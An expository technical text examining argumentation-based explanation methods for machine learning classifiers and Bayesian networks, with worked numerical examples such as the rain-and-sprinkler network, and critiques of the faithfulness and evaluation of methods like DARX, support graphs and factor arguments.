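The published definition of a support uses the same ">" as the definition of an attack. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text requires the probability to increase. Checking directly whether the definition holds requires a prediction for every possible input, over a million for twenty features.

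The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output when B is 0 and lowers it when B is 1, so A is neither a supporter nor an attacker. The same goes for B, so the graph has no arrows, even though A and B completely determine the output. Potyka and colleagues expect milder versions of this problem in real data. For example, a drug may help most patients but harm those with a particular condition.

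The toy classifier's graph is missing arrows for a different reason. With + coded as 1, only s gets an arrow to e = +, as an attacker, even though s never changes the classifier's answer for e. The features that determine that answer, d, h and n, get no arrows because the definition requires a change for every r, and each of them makes no difference for some inputs. None of the three raises P(e = +) for some inputs and lowers it for others.

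A more lenient rule would require a change in the right direction for at least one r and in the wrong direction for none. The toy classifier's graph for e would then be complete, with support from d and n and attacks from h and s, but the graph for XOR would still have no arrows. An arrow would also no longer guarantee an effect at a given input. At the all-plus input, the support from d would be the same false reason that SHAP gives.

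Features with continuous values can also change direction by themselves. Potyka and colleagues consider an anomaly detector with one feature x, which measures how far an observation lies from the average. The probability of an anomaly is

C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x²)),

and the detector flags x if C(x) is at least .7, which happens when x is more than about .92 away from 0. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, work through some values: C(−.5) is about .56, C(0) is .5 and C(1) is about .73. Raising x from −.5 therefore first lowers the probability and then raises it, so x has no single sign. Blood pressure could behave similarly in a model of health risks, since both low and high values can be warning signs.

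### Graphs for one input

A DARX handles XOR without difficulty because its signs belong to the current values of one input. If A is 1 and B is 0, the output is 1, and changing either feature makes it 0, so both current values are supports. The same is true at the other three inputs.

OR returns 1 if at least one feature is 1, like the credit penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When A and B are both 1, the naive test, which changes one feature at a time, removes both from the graph because changing either one alone leaves the output at 1. SHAP with a uniform background gives each feature a weight of .125. The average output is .75, and it rises to 1 as soon as either feature is fixed at 1, so each feature contributes .25 if it is fixed first and 0 if it is fixed second, which averages to .125. Both weights fail the naive test, but a reader learns more from them about why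 the output is 1 than from an empty graph.

| Classifier | Whole-model graph, strict rule | Whole-model graph, lenient rule | DARX for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | no arrows | no arrows | two supports at every input |
| OR | no arrows | two supports | no arrows if A and B are both 1 |
| Anomaly detector | no arrows | no arrows | an arrow only at x = 0 |

In the last row, every observation that the detector flags gets an empty graph, which is awkward for anyone who has to explain an alarm. For every x other than 0, moving x to 0 lowers the probability of an anomaly and moving it further from 0 raises it, so the dialectical test drops the arrow, as it did for the middle value in the naive Bayes example.

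The OR pattern also occurs in the toy classifier. Suppose that s, d and n are + and h is −. Then e = + has probability .60. c = + is guaranteed to win if n is +, and also if d is + and h is −. Both conditions hold here, so changing d, h or n alone leaves P(e = +) at .60. If the classifier is the large table instead of the chain, its DARX for e contains only the attack from s, which gives the reader one reason against e = + and none for it.

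For the chain, the DARX does better because it includes c. It has supports from h and n to c, a support from c to e and the attack from s. It still omits d, because P(c = +) is 1 whether d is + or −.

### When one arrow per feature is enough

Potyka and colleagues call a classifier *strongly monotonic* if, for every class and every feature, raising the feature always strictly raises the probability of the class or always strictly lowers it, whatever the other features are. If the features are also 0 or 1, the strict whole-model graph shows the effect of every feature. They conjecture that some version of this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for a graph with one argument per feature to be both correct and complete. They don't prove it, because a proof would need a rigorous definition of completeness. In the slides for their workshop talk, they state it more bluntly, as "if and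 only if".

Taken literally, the conjecture is false. A classifier that ignores one of its features isn't strongly monotonic, but a graph that leaves that feature out can be correct and complete. With an exception for unused features, the conjecture is easy to prove under the most obvious definition of completeness, which requires an arrow for every feature that can change the probability of the class for some input. If an arrow is correct for all inputs, its feature must always act strictly in one direction. The converse follows from the rule for drawing arrows.

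So the difficulty lies in deciding what completeness should mean. Compare two classifiers with features A and B, each 0 or 1:

P₁ = .1 + .4A + .4B and P₂ = .1 + .1A + .1B + .6AB.

P₁ and P₂ are both strongly monotonic, and both have a graph with two supports. In P₁, A always adds .4 to the probability, while in P₂ it adds .1 if B is 0 and .7 if B is 1. If a complete explanation has to show joint effects, strong monotonicity isn't enough.

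The paper claims that a differentiable classifier is strongly monotonic exactly when each partial derivative keeps the same sign and depends only on its own feature. Logistic regression is a counterexample. If all its weights are non-zero, increasing any one feature always raises or always lowers the predicted probability p, but the partial derivative for that feature is its weight times p(1 − p), which depends on all the features.

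No later paper seems to have settled the conjecture. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) makes a related conjecture, also without proof, that a gradient-based measure of how much one argument contributes to another's strength is faithful when all effects are monotonic. Proving it wouldn't show which classifiers a graph can explain, because it concerns strengths inside an argumentation framework.

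### Joint arguments, collective arrows and intervals

One way to capture joint effects is to add arguments about several features together. In the slides, a high income makes an applicant's other features irrelevant to a loan decision, so "income is not high and the applicant has a university degree" becomes an argument. The number of possible arguments grows quickly. Twenty features with two values each give 760 arguments about pairs of values, and nearly 3.5 billion about combinations of any size.

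Joint arguments don't automatically solve the OR problem either. Suppose an analyst treats A and B as one variable whose current value is (1, 1). Of its three alternative values, only (0, 0) changes the output, so the joint argument passes the naive test but fails the dialectical one. The argument that "at least one of A and B is 1" would pass, but the analyst has to know to try that combination.

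Another remedy is an arrow with several sources. In the usual frameworks with collective attacks, such an arrow takes effect only if all its sources are accepted. That suits a drug and a medical condition that are harmful only together, but not OR, where either feature is enough. Potyka and colleagues also suggest attaching logical formulas to arguments, which could express "A or B" directly.

They suggest dividing a feature's range into intervals when its effect changes direction. In the anomaly detector, raising x lowers the probability when x is below 0 and raises it when x is above 0, so two intervals are enough. The points where the direction changes are hard to find in a large neural network. Very narrow intervals make the graph unnecessarily large, while an interval that is too wide may hide an effect or give it the wrong sign.

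An arrow can still fail the dialectical test when the analyst divides x into intervals. Suppose the intervals are low, middle and high, and low and high values are equally anomalous. Replacing "high" with "low" then changes nothing, so the arrow fails. The analyst would also have to restrict the comparison to the middle interval.

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* limits the claim instead of enlarging the graph. It calls a signed score *locally* faithful if the sign is right for all sufficiently small changes to the feature. At x = −.5, a negative score for x is right for any change smaller than 1, and at x = −.1 for any change smaller than .2. The paper proves that the gradient gives the strongest such guarantees one can hope for, and that any method with similar guarantees must agree with it in sign. At x = 0, however, the gradient is zero, although any change to x makes an anomaly more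 probable.

All but the last of these remedies add material to the explanation. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that extra structure can make an explanation harder to understand. None of the examples above measures how much detail a reader can understand.

### Using the split points of a random forest

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so a program can find every point at which a feature's effect might change by reading the thresholds off the trees. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, build an argument graph from these intervals. It has three layers:

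- one argument for each interval or value of each feature,
- one argument for each rule, meaning each path through a tree to one of its answers,
- one argument for each class.

Arguments for different intervals of the same feature attack each other, and an interval attacks every rule it contradicts. A rule supports its own class and attacks the others. Potyka and colleagues evaluate the graph with a semantics that accepts a class if its accepted supporters outnumber its accepted attackers. This reproduces the forest's vote.

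They prove that every complete assignment of "accepted" and "rejected" to the arguments matches a decision of the forest, and that every decision has a matching assignment unless the vote is tied. Calling the graph "complete" therefore means that it covers all of these decisions, not just each feature's separate effect.

One tree in the medical example also computes OR. It diagnoses a patient as positive if symptom A is present, and if A is absent, it checks symptom B and diagnoses positive if B is present. For a patient with both symptoms, a DARX that treated the tree as a black box would be empty. In the forest's graph, the rule "A is present, so positive" is accepted, and the presence of A defeats the rule that uses B. That describes what the tree does, because it never checks B for this patient. A tree that checked B first would give the same diagnoses but have a different graph.

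This completeness makes the graph large. The number of arguments grows linearly with the size of the forest, and the number of arrows can grow quadratically. Potyka and colleagues therefore use the graph mainly to look for short reasons. In the two-tree medical example, having symptom B and being 35 or younger is enough for a positive diagnosis.

Finding such reasons exactly is hard. Just deciding whether any input leads to a tie is NP-complete, even if all features are 0 or 1 and no tree has more than four leaves. Potyka and colleagues instead sample combinations of intervals and look for reasons that are *almost sufficient*. A reason is almost sufficient if at least 90% of the untied samples containing it get the class in question. They also require the reason to raise the class's probability by at least a tenth of its previous value.

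Drawing 10,000 samples took less than a minute on a laptop. In a forest trained to recognise poisonous mushrooms, a foul odour gave the answer "poisonous" in 99% of the relevant samples. For a forest trained on iris flowers, the method listed petal lengths of 5.0 to 5.14 cm, 5.14 to 5.2 cm and 5.2 to 5.25 cm as three separate reasons for the same species, though a person would presumably want a single reason.

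In diabetes data, a value between 1.180 and 1.181 on one risk score counted as an almost sufficient reason for a positive result, with an estimate of 93% from 44 samples. Forty-four samples are too few to be confident that the true figure exceeds 90%. The sampling is also as likely to select this tiny interval as any other interval of the feature, regardless of how many patients fall into each.

### Explaining every decision from a sample

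An analyst may have access only to a sample of a classifier's decisions. In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) study minimal sufficient reasons that have to hold only for the cases in such a sample, not for every possible input.

Amgoud and colleagues want two things from a method that produces such explanations. *Success* means that every case in the sample gets at least one explanation. *Coherence* means that explanations for different classes never fit the same possible input. If they did, at least one would be wrong, because that input has only one class. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee both properties for every classifier and every sample.

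Three patients are enough to see why. Each has exactly one of three symptoms, and the classifier gives each a different diagnosis.

| Patient | Cough | Rash | Fever | Diagnosis | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | A | cough | no rash, no fever |
| 2 | no | yes | no | B | rash | no cough, no fever |
| 3 | no | no | yes | C | fever | no cough, no rash |

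These are the only minimal explanations in the sample. Any two short ones clash because a patient could have both symptoms, and any two long ones clash because a patient could have no symptoms. With three patients and only two kinds of explanation, at least two patients must get the same kind, so a method that explains all three can't be coherent.

Amgoud and colleagues use argumentation to decide which explanations to keep. Each explanation becomes an argument for its class, and two arguments attack each other if they fit a common input but support different classes. A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. Their methods select some of these extensions, for instance those that explain the most cases, and keep only the arguments that appear in all the selected ones. This guarantees coherence, but in the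 example with three patients the extensions are tied and share no argument, so no patient gets an explanation.

In the experiments, every possible input was generated for five datasets, and the method was given only some of these inputs. The table shows the percentage of arguments that no other argument attacked.

| Share of all inputs sampled | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Recidivism |
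|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 3.48 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 7.78 | 13.18 | 13.76 | 16.39 | 2.84 |
| 93.75% | 50.48 | 60.36 | 66.66 | 50.74 | 38.96 |

The most cautious method, which keeps only unattacked arguments, explained no cases in any dataset. Selecting the extensions with the most arguments explained 40% to 60% of cases, and selecting those that cover the most cases explained 14% to 96%.

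The percentages in the table are only a rough guide to the share of explanations that are correct, although Amgoud and colleagues treat them as that share. When two arguments attack each other, one of them may still be true. An unattacked argument may also be false, because coherence only prevents explanations from contradicting one another. Suppose a sample from XOR contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), with outputs 0 and 1. "B is 0" and "B is 1" are coherent explanations of the two outputs, but both fail when A is 1. The experiments also draw from all combinations of feature values, and Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that real cases may occupy a small part of that space.

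The impossibility depends on requiring minimal explanations. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) shows that success and coherence are compatible without that requirement. The simplest way to get both is to list all of a case's feature values, for example "cough, no rash, no fever". Different cases differ in at least one feature value, so these explanations never clash, but they are as long as the input. The paper also introduces less trivial methods that guarantee both properties, some of which run in polynomial time.

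The theorem doesn't apply to a DARX. An arrow in a DARX doesn't mean that a value is sufficient for the answer, and the algorithm can query the classifier on new inputs instead of relying on a fixed sample. But like the cautious method, the DARX algorithm avoids errors by discarding candidates, and it may have none left.

### What to report beside a violation rate

The violation rate of a DARX is zero for every classifier, so it can't be used to distinguish a full graph from an empty one. An evaluator should also report what share of the influential features appear in the explanation. Counting only features that matter when changed alone would miss the OR problem, so a feature should count as influential if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose joint change alters the probability being explained.

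In the earlier input to the toy classifier, s, d and n are + and h is −. Changing s alone alters P(e = +), and so does changing n together with either d or h. All four features are therefore influential. The violation rates below are for the dialectical test.

| Explanation of e = + | Features cited | Violation rate | Share of influential features cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | none | no arrows to test | 0% |
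| DARX for the large table | s | 0% | 25% |
| DARX for the chain | s, h, n | 0% | 75% |
| SHAP | s, d, h, n | 75% | 100% |

SHAP's weights here are −.197 for s, .128 for n, and .051 each for d and h. By violation rate alone, SHAP is by far the worst of the four, but it is the only one that includes every feature involved.

An average can hide such cases. The DARX for the large table cites every influential feature at twelve of the sixteen inputs, half of them at two, and a quarter of them at the other two. The average is 84%, but at one input the graph contains no reason for the predicted answer. An evaluator should therefore also report how often a graph is empty or contains no support for the answer.

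For larger classifiers, checking every joint change is impossible, but checking pairs is often feasible. With twenty two-valued features, there are 20 single changes and 190 changes of two features, so each explained input needs 211 predictions, including the one for the original input. These checks would detect two interchangeable reasons but not three, because if any one of three features is enough for the answer, the answer changes only when all three are changed.

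## Extracting arguments from a Bayesian network

People use a Bayesian network by entering what they have observed, the *evidence*, and asking for the probability of something they haven't observed. The answer is a *posterior* probability, whereas the *prior* is the probability the network gives without the evidence. To explain a posterior, we have to say how the evidence changed the probability, preferably in chains of argument that a doctor or a judge can follow from the evidence to the conclusion.

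A list of important variables doesn't provide such chains. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, gives the example of a patient with bronchitis who may be short of breath. SHAP can detect that the bronchitis matters, but it can't directly show whether it matters more because bronchitis itself causes shortness of breath, or because it suggests that the patient smokes and so may have lung cancer.

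### Explaining away

Putting a sign on each of the network's arrows isn't enough either. Take a network in which rain and a sprinkler can each make the grass wet. Rain has probability .2, the sprinkler is on with probability .3, and the two are independent.

| Rain | Sprinkler | P(wet grass) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | on | .99 |
| yes | off | .90 |
| no | on | .80 |
| no | off | .05 |

Rain and a running sprinkler each make wet grass more probable, and wet grass makes each of them more probable. But a running sprinkler has no bearing on rain until someone sees that the grass is wet, and then it counts against rain. Somebody who chained the two positive influences would wrongly conclude that a running sprinkler counts towards rain.

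To see this, suppose first that we only know the grass is wet. Averaged over the sprinkler, the probability of wet grass is .3 × .99 + .7 × .90 = .927 if it rained and .3 × .80 + .7 × .05 = .275 if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives

P(rain | wet) = (.2 × .927) / (.2 × .927 + .8 × .275) = .457.

If we also learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of wet grass rises from .927 to .99 with rain and from .275 to .80 without it, and the probability of rain falls to .236. The sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, so we have less reason to think it rained. This is called *explaining away*.

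The effects are easier to compare in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and on this scale the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up.

| Evidence | P(rain) | Change in log-odds from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| none | .200 | 0 |
| sprinkler on | .200 | 0 |
| wet grass | .457 | +1.215 |
| wet grass and sprinkler on | .236 | +.213 |

The separate effects are +1.215 and 0, but the joint effect is +.213. An explanation that treated the two observations as independent arguments and added their effects would put the probability of rain at .457, nearly twice the correct value.

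Single-change tests, like those behind DARX and influence-driven explanations, get both signs right here. With the sprinkler on, changing the grass from wet to dry lowers the probability of rain from .236 to .012, so wet grass is a support. With the grass wet, turning the sprinkler off raises the probability to .818, so the running sprinkler is an attack. In a larger network, though, evidence often affects the conclusion through unobserved variables, and someone still has to decide which arrows can be joined into a chain.

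### Support graphs

Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, designed a method with courts in mind, because lawyers and judges are more used to arguments than to probabilities. Its first phase builds a *support graph*, which contains every route by which evidence could influence the variable of interest. This phase doesn't use the evidence itself, so the same graph can be reused when new evidence comes in.

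The algorithm starts from the variable of interest and keeps adding supporters. A variable V can get support from

- a parent, meaning a variable with an arrow to V,
- a child, meaning a variable that V has an arrow to,
- another parent of one of V's children.

The third kind of step links rain directly to the sprinkler. The algorithm keeps a list of forbidden variables for each branch to rule out the false chain through the wet grass. After a step to a child, it forbids the child's other parents, unless an arrow joins them to V. After a step to another parent, it forbids the child they share. It also forbids every variable already on the branch, which prevents circular reasoning. In the graph for rain, wet grass and the sprinkler are direct supporters, and neither has supporters of its own.

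A criminal case has a longer chain of support. In this network, a motive makes it more probable that the suspect committed the crime and that a psychologist reports a motive. A DNA match can come from the suspect or from an identical twin. In the support graph, the crime's direct supporters are the motive, the DNA match and the twin, and the psychologist's report supports the motive. By the paper's probability tables, a DNA match raises the probability of guilt from 3.5% to 78%, and learning that the suspect has an identical twin brings it back to 3.5%.

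Once there is evidence, the second phase prunes the graph. If the court knows that there was a motive and a DNA match, this step removes the psychologist's report, because it matters only through the motive, and the twin, because nobody has established whether there is one. Each remaining variable and its supporters then form a rule, such as "motive and DNA match, therefore guilty". A measure of strength determines which of the two possible conclusions the rule supports.

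Timmer and colleagues use two such measures. The likelihood ratio, which appeared earlier in the naive Bayes formula, measures how far the evidence shifts the odds. The *posterior odds* measure how probable the outcome is given the evidence. For wet grass and a running sprinkler, the likelihood ratio is .99/.80, or about 1.24, in favour of rain, while the posterior odds are about 3.2 to 1 against it. The argument's conclusion is therefore that it rained under the first measure, and that it didn't under the second. Both labels are correct, but a reader who sees only the first could easily think that rain is the more probable explanation.

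The same thing happens in their main example, a lawsuit over a car crash. The passenger claims the driver was speeding and lost control, while the driver claims the drunk passenger pulled the handbrake. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 in favour of "the driver lost control", because the car certainly skidded. But the posterior odds are more than 60,000 to 1 against it, because loss of control was improbable to begin with and the handbrake explains the skid.

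These strengths come from the network's own probabilities, so in principle they are exact. They are still worth checking, because the paper's graph of posterior odds labels the handbrake claim false, while its tables give odds of roughly 7,350 to 1 in favour of it.

Argumentation plays a small part in the result. Most argumentation systems put the reasons for and against a conclusion into opposing arguments, but here a single argument contains all of them, and its conclusion holds "because or despite" its premises. The only attacks come from arguments for the opposite outcome, so the semantics only selects the stronger outcome at each step. Čyras and colleagues therefore classify the method as using support relations only.

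Merging the reasons hides what each premise contributed. In the grass example, the label of 1.24 applies to both observations together, so a reader can't tell that one counts strongly towards rain and the other against it.

Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, in *Explaining Legal Bayesian Networks Using Support Graphs*, ran into this problem with a network about a murder. The suspect, Jack, is accused of stabbing a woman named Lulu. His DNA matches blood from the scene, and a witness who may be jealous of him says that he was near her house. The support graph has three branches:

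| Branch | Evidence used | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The blood is Jack's | DNA match | 498 |
| Jack was near the house | DNA match and testimony | 594 |
| Jack loved Lulu, so the witness was jealous | testimony | 1.26 |

The second branch looks like the strongest, but much of its strength presumably comes from the DNA match, which the first branch has already used. A reader who took the branches as independent and multiplied the ratios would get about 373,000, counting both pieces of evidence twice. Timmer and colleagues concede that they can't say which observation in the second branch matters most, and that some premises may even lower the probability of the conclusion. (A smaller example in the same paper has a simpler error. It gives a DNA match a likelihood ratio of 1.22, but the tables beside it imply 19.)

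This helps explain why *Explanation from Specification* describes its explanations as faithful for a class of networks, while Čyras and colleagues call them approximate. The strengths can be exact even though the graph doesn't fully describe the calculation.

The method also has two practical limits. Every variable must have exactly two values, because the strength measures compare two outcomes. The support graph is no larger than the network if the network has no loops, but with loops it can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables.

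### Factor arguments

Sevilla tries to separate the contributions that a support graph merges. A *factor argument* is a route, or several joined routes, from pieces of evidence to the variable of interest, the *target*. At each step, one of the network's probability tables turns beliefs about some variables into a belief about another. The method works as follows:

1. Find every simple path from a piece of evidence to the target, leaving out paths that run through another observed variable.
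2. Join these paths in all possible combinations and calculate the effect of each combination on the target.
3. Compare the effect of each combination with the product of its parts' effects. If the two are close, present the parts separately. Otherwise keep them together.
4. Discard any argument that is part of a larger one, and sort the rest by strength.

The effect of a single step on a variable Y is

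Δ_Y = Σ (φ · Δ₁ · … · Δₙ) / Σ φ.

Here φ is the probability table, and Δ₁ to Δₙ are the beliefs about the premises. For an observed variable, Δ is 1 for the observed value and 0 for the others. Both sums run over all the variables in the table except Y. The division is meant to remove what the table implies about Y without any evidence. An argument's strength is the logarithm of the ratio of its effect on one outcome of the target to its average effect on the others, so a positive strength supports that outcome.

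The formula can be checked by hand on the grass. If wet grass is the only premise, the numerator is .99 + .90 = 1.89 for rain and .80 + .05 = .85 for no rain. The denominators are equal and cancel. The strength is therefore ln(1.89/.85), or .799. The other two rows work the same way:

| Argument for rain | Strength by the formula | Exact change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| wet grass | +.799 | +1.215 |
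| sprinkler on | 0 | 0 |
| wet grass and sprinkler on | +.213 | +.213 |

The first row is wrong because the formula gives "sprinkler on" and "sprinkler off" equal weight, although the sprinkler is on only 30% of the time. The third row is exact because the sprinkler's state is known.

Step 3 is to decide whether to split the joint argument. The parts add up to .799 and the whole is .213, a difference of .586. A threshold of .5, which Sevilla uses in two of his worked examples, would keep the two observations together and give the right answer. A threshold of .6 would split them, and the user would read that wet grass supports rain and that the sprinkler is irrelevant.

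The threshold also matters when two observations reinforce each other. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, consider variables A and B, each true with probability 1/2, and a variable C that is true only if both are. Learning that A is true multiplies the odds of C by 3, and so does learning that B is true. Treating these effects as independent would multiply the odds by 9, from 1:3 to 3:1, giving C a probability of 75% when it is actually certain.

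A large network has too many paths to try every combination, so the algorithm can limit the length of the paths and how many it joins. With those limits, it may miss a joint effect. In a final pass, it merges any two remaining arguments that depend on each other.

### Putting the arguments into words

Sevilla turns each step into a sentence, using a template that depends on the direction of the reasoning. If the premises are parents of the conclusion, the step is *causal* and the template uses "causes". If the step goes from a child to a parent, it is *evidential* and the template uses "is evidence that". An *intercausal* step is an evidential one in which another possible cause changes the inference, as the sprinkler does. Sevilla and colleagues add a word for strength: "strongly" for a change in log-odds above 1, "moderately" for one between .5 and 1, and "weakly" for one between .1 and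 .5.

Intercausal steps also have a contrastive template, which gives the usual conclusion and then how the other cause changes it. Applied to the grass example, it would produce something like "Usually, if the grass is wet, then it has rained. Since the sprinkler was on, we cannot be more certain that it has rained." The first sentence is false, because the probability of rain given only wet grass is .457. The second is much too weak, because learning that the sprinkler was on roughly halves that probability.

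A shorter template, which gives only the evidence and the conclusion, does worse. It would produce the explanation that since the grass is wet and the sprinkler was on, "we infer that" it has rained, even though the probability of rain is .236. The templates give the outcome that the evidence *favours*, which may be improbable. Stating the prior and posterior probabilities next to the sentence would prevent this misreading.

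The verbs in Sevilla's sentences can also mislead. Two networks can represent the same probabilities with some of their arrows reversed, and Sevilla's sentences could change from "causes" to "is evidence that" between them. Timmer and colleagues, by contrast, prove that networks with the same independences produce the same support graph. The change of verb is reasonable if whoever built the network meant its arrows to be causal. If an algorithm chose the arrows to fit the data, the calculation doesn't justify the word "causes".

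### How close the scores come

Sevilla and colleagues call the step formula "purely heuristic", so its accuracy has to be tested. Sevilla tested it on two medical networks: ASIA, a small textbook network about lung disease, and ALARM, which has 37 variables. For 200 random combinations of evidence and target in each network, Sevilla multiplied the prior odds by the effects of all the arguments found and compared the result with the output of *message passing*, a standard algorithm in which neighbouring parts of a network exchange updates until the numbers settle. The rows marked "prior only" show the error from ignoring the evidence. Errors in probability are in percentage points.

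| Network | Method | Mean error | Median error | 95th percentile | Median error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | factor arguments | 7.78 | 4.97 | 27.80 | .77 |
| ASIA | prior only | 17.20 | 5.47 | 86.97 | .86 |
| ALARM | factor arguments | 8.55 | 3.43 | 37.26 | 1.63 |
| ALARM | prior only | 22.41 | 10.72 | 81.75 | 1.62 |

The arguments prevent most of the very large errors in probability. For the typical query on ALARM, however, their log-odds error is no smaller than the error from ignoring the evidence. A log-odds error of 1.63 means the odds are off by a factor of about five. Since the words for strength depend on log-odds, an error of that size could change "weakly" to "strongly".

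The true errors may be larger or smaller than these. Message passing is exact only for networks without loops, and both of these networks have loops. The test therefore measures agreement with another approximation, and neither paper reports a comparison of the scores with exact inference.

Sevilla and colleagues later repeated the comparison on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, again with 200 random queries each. The mean error in probability was between .07 and .14, which they describe as "somewhat large". The rank correlation with message passing was at least .92, so queries with a higher posterior mostly got a higher estimate. This is useful for ranking conclusions, but it doesn't make the stated strengths accurate, since even a method that halved every probability would have a perfect rank correlation.

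The 2024 paper also evaluated the explanations with people in the medical domain, who found factor arguments significantly more useful for understanding a network's reasoning than an existing explanation method. Their judgement of usefulness can't replace a check of the numbers, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give.

### When the contributions really add

In some models, separate contributions do add up exactly. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, base their explanations on the *weight of evidence*, an idea that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and that I. J. Good later popularised. The weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h is

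woe(h : e) = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)],

and Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence.

For the grass, the prior log-odds of rain are −1.386 and the two observations have a combined weight of +.213, which gives −1.173, or a probability of .236. Keeping the prior separate shows that the evidence slightly favours rain but that rain is still improbable. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wanted this separation because even experts tend to neglect priors. It doesn't remove the difficulty, though, since seven of the ten machine learning practitioners in their study struggled with prior class probabilities during the tutorial.

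Splitting the weight between two observations requires a further rule:

woe(h : e₁, e₂) = woe(h : e₁) + woe(h : e₂ | e₁).

The second term is the weight of e₂ for someone who already knows e₁. The sum is therefore always exact, but the parts can depend on the order. If we learn about the grass first, the weights are +1.215 for the wet grass and −1.002 for the sprinkler. If we learn about the sprinkler first, they are 0 for the sprinkler and +.213 for the wet grass. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives +.714 for the wet grass and −.501 for the sprinkler. These also add up to +.213, but neither matches the weight of that finding in either order.

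In naive Bayes the order of the evidence makes no difference, because the features are independent once the class is known. Suppose we don't know about the sprinkler but have heard thunder, which has probability .4 if it rains and .1 if it doesn't, whatever the state of the grass. Thunder then has a weight of ln 4, or 1.386, whether we hear it before or after seeing the grass. Adding 1.386 for the thunder and 1.215 for the grass to the prior log-odds gives log-odds of 1.215 and a probability of .771, exactly as Bayes' rule does. In this case, a list of separate arguments accurately describes the inference.

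The weights can still fail the dialectical test. In the earlier naive Bayes example, the middle value B has a weight of +.405, although it fails as a positive reason.

To keep explanations short, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues group related features and rule out the alternatives in stages when there are many classes. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first give the evidence that the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then the evidence that it is flu rather than another viral disease.

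This method's weights require the probability of the features given the class, but most classifiers compute only the probability of the class given the features. For a black box, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions. When a full model is impractical, they use naive Bayes. The weights then add exactly within the fitted model, even if the classifier itself combines features differently.

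Their test of the estimates doesn't cover this error, as they acknowledge, because both the explained model and the fitted one were naive Bayes. In the grass example, the naive Bayes approximation would assign +1.215 to the wet grass and 0 to the sprinkler, repeating the earlier mistake. An analyst can catch it by adding the weights to the prior and comparing the result (.457) with the original model's output (.236).

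## Checking an argumentation framework that stands in for the model

An argumentation framework can stand in for a classifier, just as a naive Bayes model fitted to the classifier's predictions can. The framework may compute exactly the same numbers as the classifier, only approximate them, or make the decision itself from scores that a machine learning model supplies. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) sort the literature similarly in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*. They call an approach "approximated" if one model mimics the other, "segmented" if the outputs of one feed into the other, and "synergistic" if the two are merged, though they note that the boundaries aren't clear-cut.

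The right test depends on how the framework relates to the classifier. If the framework is meant to equal the classifier, it should reproduce every number in it, so a single mismatch is a bug. If it approximates the classifier, the evaluator should measure how large the errors are and where they occur. If the framework itself makes the decision, it can't differ from the calculation it explains, and any doubts are about the scores that go into it.

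### A logistic unit as a framework

The simplest exact translation starts from a *logistic unit*, which is a logistic regression model or a single neuron in some neural networks. The unit multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the *bias*, and turns the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, turns such a unit into a quantitative bipolar framework as follows:

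- Each feature becomes an argument whose strength is the feature's value, which must lie between 0 and 1.
- A positive weight becomes a support and a negative weight an attack, and the arrow keeps the weight.
- The bias b becomes the base score β = φ(b) of the argument for the output.

The strength of the output is then

φ(ln(β/(1 − β)) + Σ wᵢsᵢ),

where sᵢ is the strength of argument i and wᵢ is the weight on its arrow. The logarithm reverses φ, so the first term is just the bias again, and the formula is the unit's own calculation.

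Take a unit with a bias of −1 and two features with weights 2 and −.5. Its base score is φ(−1), or .269.

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Strength of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .5 | .622 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | .182 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | .731 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | .269 |

When both features are 1, changing x₁ to 0 lowers the output from .622 to .182, and changing x₂ to 0 raises it to .731. The support from x₁ and the attack from x₂ therefore both pass the dialectical test.

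When x₁ is 0, however, the framework still has a support arrow from x₁, because the weight hasn't changed. A DARX would have an attack in its place, because the current value makes the output less probable than the alternative would. The signs in Potyka's translation, like those in the graphs of Rago, Baroni and Toni, show the effect of increasing a feature.

The base score is also easy to misread as a prior probability. It is the output when every feature is 0, so it depends on how the features were coded. If an analyst replaces x₂ with 1 − x₂, the bias has to become −1.5 and the new feature's weight +.5 to keep the outputs the same. The base score drops from .269 to .182 and the attack becomes a support, although the classifier is the same. Both frameworks are exact, so a reader needs to know what a value of 0 means for each feature to interpret the base score.

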